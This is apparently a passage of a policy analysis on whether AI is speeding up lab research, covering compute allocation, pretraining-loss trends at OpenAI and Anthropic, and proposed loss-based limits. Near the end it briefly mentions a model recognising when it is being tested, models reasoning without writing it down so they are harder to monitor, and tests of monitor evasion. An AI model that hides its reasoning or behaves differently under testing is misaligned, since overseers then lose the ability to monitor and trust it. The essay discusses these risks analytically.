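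The weakest assumption is that the price of extra compute stays constant. Anthropic paid "significantly more" for short-term compute in the third quarter of 2026 than under its long contracts, and any chips it moved from customers to research would have cost it revenue. If the price rises as a lab uses more, the lab will stop buying sooner. The table below applies Tadepalli's formula to METR's 80% estimate, for a lab whose researchers become twice as productive:

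| Price of extra compute each time the lab's research compute doubles | Increase in research compute | AI's share of the acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 2.00 times | 44% |
| Rises by 15% | 1.66 times | 50% |
| Doubles | 1.28 times | 62% |
| Rises to 2.5 times | 1.23 times | 64% |
| The lab can't get any more | None | 80% |

The claim that AI's share is below half does not hold if the price rises by more than about 15% per doubling, which seems quite likely in a market this tight.

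The exponents are less of a problem. If compute keeps pace with labour, AI's share stays below half as long as the exponent on labour is under 0.625. Barlark notes that, by Epoch AI's estimates, labs spend less on staff than on research compute. If labs spend on each input in proportion to what it contributes, that would put the exponent on labour under 0.5 and AI's share under 40%.

Tadepalli also considers whether Anthropic was slow to move compute into research, but finds this hard to believe because labs think about compute allocation all the time. One employee told METR that researchers were "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute", which suggests that more chips would have helped but doesn't show that Anthropic got them.

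As a rough check, Anthropic's accounts don't fit Tadepalli's argument very well. For extra compute to explain 36% of the acceleration, research compute would have to be about 1.67 times its level on the old trend. But the company's total compute spending grew about fourfold a year from 2023 to 2025, and in the first half of 2026 it was 3.8 times its level a year earlier. That growth didn't speed up, so the extra research compute would have to come from compute used to serve customers. Research was about 60% of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025, according to Epoch AI, and 1.67 times 60% is 100%, which would leave nothing for customers.

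If research took 70% of compute spending in 2026, research spending would be about 1.17 times the old trend, enough to explain roughly 11% of the acceleration. This calculation uses dollars instead of chip-hours, and chips may have become cheaper. The 2025 split also comes from press reports. Even so, the calculation suggests that compute had a smaller effect than Tadepalli estimates.

Monthly figures for Anthropic's research compute, in chip-hours, from before and after October 2025 would settle most of the dispute, but they are undisclosed. If research compute had been growing fourfold a year and then grew 6.7-fold in the following year, Tadepalli's explanation would fit. If it kept growing fourfold, most of METR's 80% would be attributable to AI. METR saw training compute for each area of Anthropic's research. According to Barlark, it said publicly only that training compute didn't explain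 the acceleration and that it saw no significant bottleneck in experiment compute over the next year, without giving the growth rate of research compute.

Outsiders could use the same figure to work out how much AI is speeding up individual researchers. Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't part of the assessment, assumes that compute grew no faster than before. If better methods normally supply half to two-thirds of the growth in effective compute, they would have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the growth rate. Cotra widens this to 2–3 times to allow for uncertainty. If labour and experiment compute are equally important, labour would have to rise by the square of that, or 4–9 times, and perhaps by 10 times now that the easier ideas are gone. Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times. But if research compute grew along with labour, a 2–3 times increase in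 labour would have been enough at the start.

### Pretraining loss as another measure

To measure pretraining loss, a lab gives the model text it hasn't seen and records the probability the model assigned to each token that came next. The loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities. A model that always gives the right token a 50% chance has a loss of 0.69, and one that always gives it a 60% chance has a loss of 0.51.

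On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published loss figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5, measured on part of OpenAI's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast.

That ratio is so large partly because the earlier progress was slow. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied the accumulated research all at once. If so, the recent rate may not last. The measurement is also in doubt, since OpenAI admits that its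 test set is small and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is an artefact.

OpenAI published the losses without the compute used for each model, so outsiders can't tell how much of the fall in loss came from larger runs and how much from better methods. gw thinks larger runs played a part.

Anthropic responded on 4 December with its own curve. Loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026, or about 0.020 a year. By November, its best released model, Fable 5.2, had reached 0.237, a rate of about 0.022 a year since April, so someone looking only at released models would see almost no acceleration. An unreleased model had reached 0.225, which raises the rate since April to about 0.043 a year, roughly twice the earlier rate.

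The faster fall in pretraining loss is some evidence against nostalgebraist's explanation, because that loss doesn't depend directly on reinforcement learning. Models trained with reinforcement learning might, however, help produce better pretraining data. The comparison also relies on very few models, and a different starting date would change the result.

Outsiders can't tell from the two companies' numbers which one is ahead, because loss depends partly on the test data and on how a model divides text into tokens.

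### Why loss can miss large improvements

Loss doesn't include what a model gains after pretraining, as Kaplan's figures for OpenAI show:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss, but o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. A rule that banned models with a loss below 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable.

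The opposite mismatch appeared in 2026, when the loss of OpenAI's models began falling much faster but improvement in their capability scores sped up much less. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes METR's hypothesis that the mismatch arises because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. METR presented the hypothesis in a research note that it reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports.

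### Would a limit on loss slow progress?

Loss has advantages as the basis for the limits Pachocki proposed. It summarises broad ability in one number, doesn't reach a maximum score as benchmarks do, and can give early warning of abilities that nobody has tested. A lab can also measure it before reinforcement learning begins. Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool and that researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

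Besides the problem with reinforcement learning, Kaplan worries that labs could easily make loss look worse. A lab could change the last part of training or add other training objectives, then recover the model's abilities during reinforcement learning. Customers don't pay for low loss, so the lab would lose very little by doing this. Making a capability score look worse would require either selling a weaker product or lying about the results. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z, which could be extremely capable and still have infinite perplexity. An auditor would notice that change, but might miss a subtler one.

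Kaplan also objects that a limit on pretraining would push labs towards heavier reinforcement learning on smaller models, which may be less safe. In Anthropic's automated tests, the score for misaligned behaviour was lower for Fable 5.2, the largest of four related models, than for Haiku 5.5, the smallest (2.67 against 3.19). This is weak evidence, as Kaplan acknowledges, because Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested. OpenAI, by contrast, worries that models with stronger pretraining can do more reasoning without writing it down, which makes them harder to monitor.

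A limit on loss, like a delay to large training runs, could create a software overhang, in which unused improvements build up. Larsen and colleagues share this concern but still think a limit would be useful, because it would delay capabilities and regulators could improve it over time. They would also prefer to restrict research into pretraining methods. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and combine it with capability scores, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up research.

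### Which questions can compute answer?

| Question | Figures needed |
|---|---|
| Is a lab putting more computing power into research? | Research compute over time |
| Did it stay within a cap on research compute? | Audited compute allocation |
| Are its pretraining methods becoming more efficient? | Compute for each pretraining run, and loss on the same test text |
| Is its best model becoming more capable? | Capability scores, including for unreleased models |
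| How much is AI speeding up its research? | Research compute, capability scores, staffing and AI's share of the work |

Compute figures alone are enough to answer the first two questions, as long as the lab and its auditor agree on what counts as research. A regulator could easily misread the figures when trying to answer the others. If research compute doubled while capabilities improved at the same rate as before, the lab might be running out of easy ideas, or it might be preparing to train a much stronger model. Monthly loss figures for unreleased models would help distinguish the two, but the lab could still be making large gains through reinforcement learning that loss wouldn't show.
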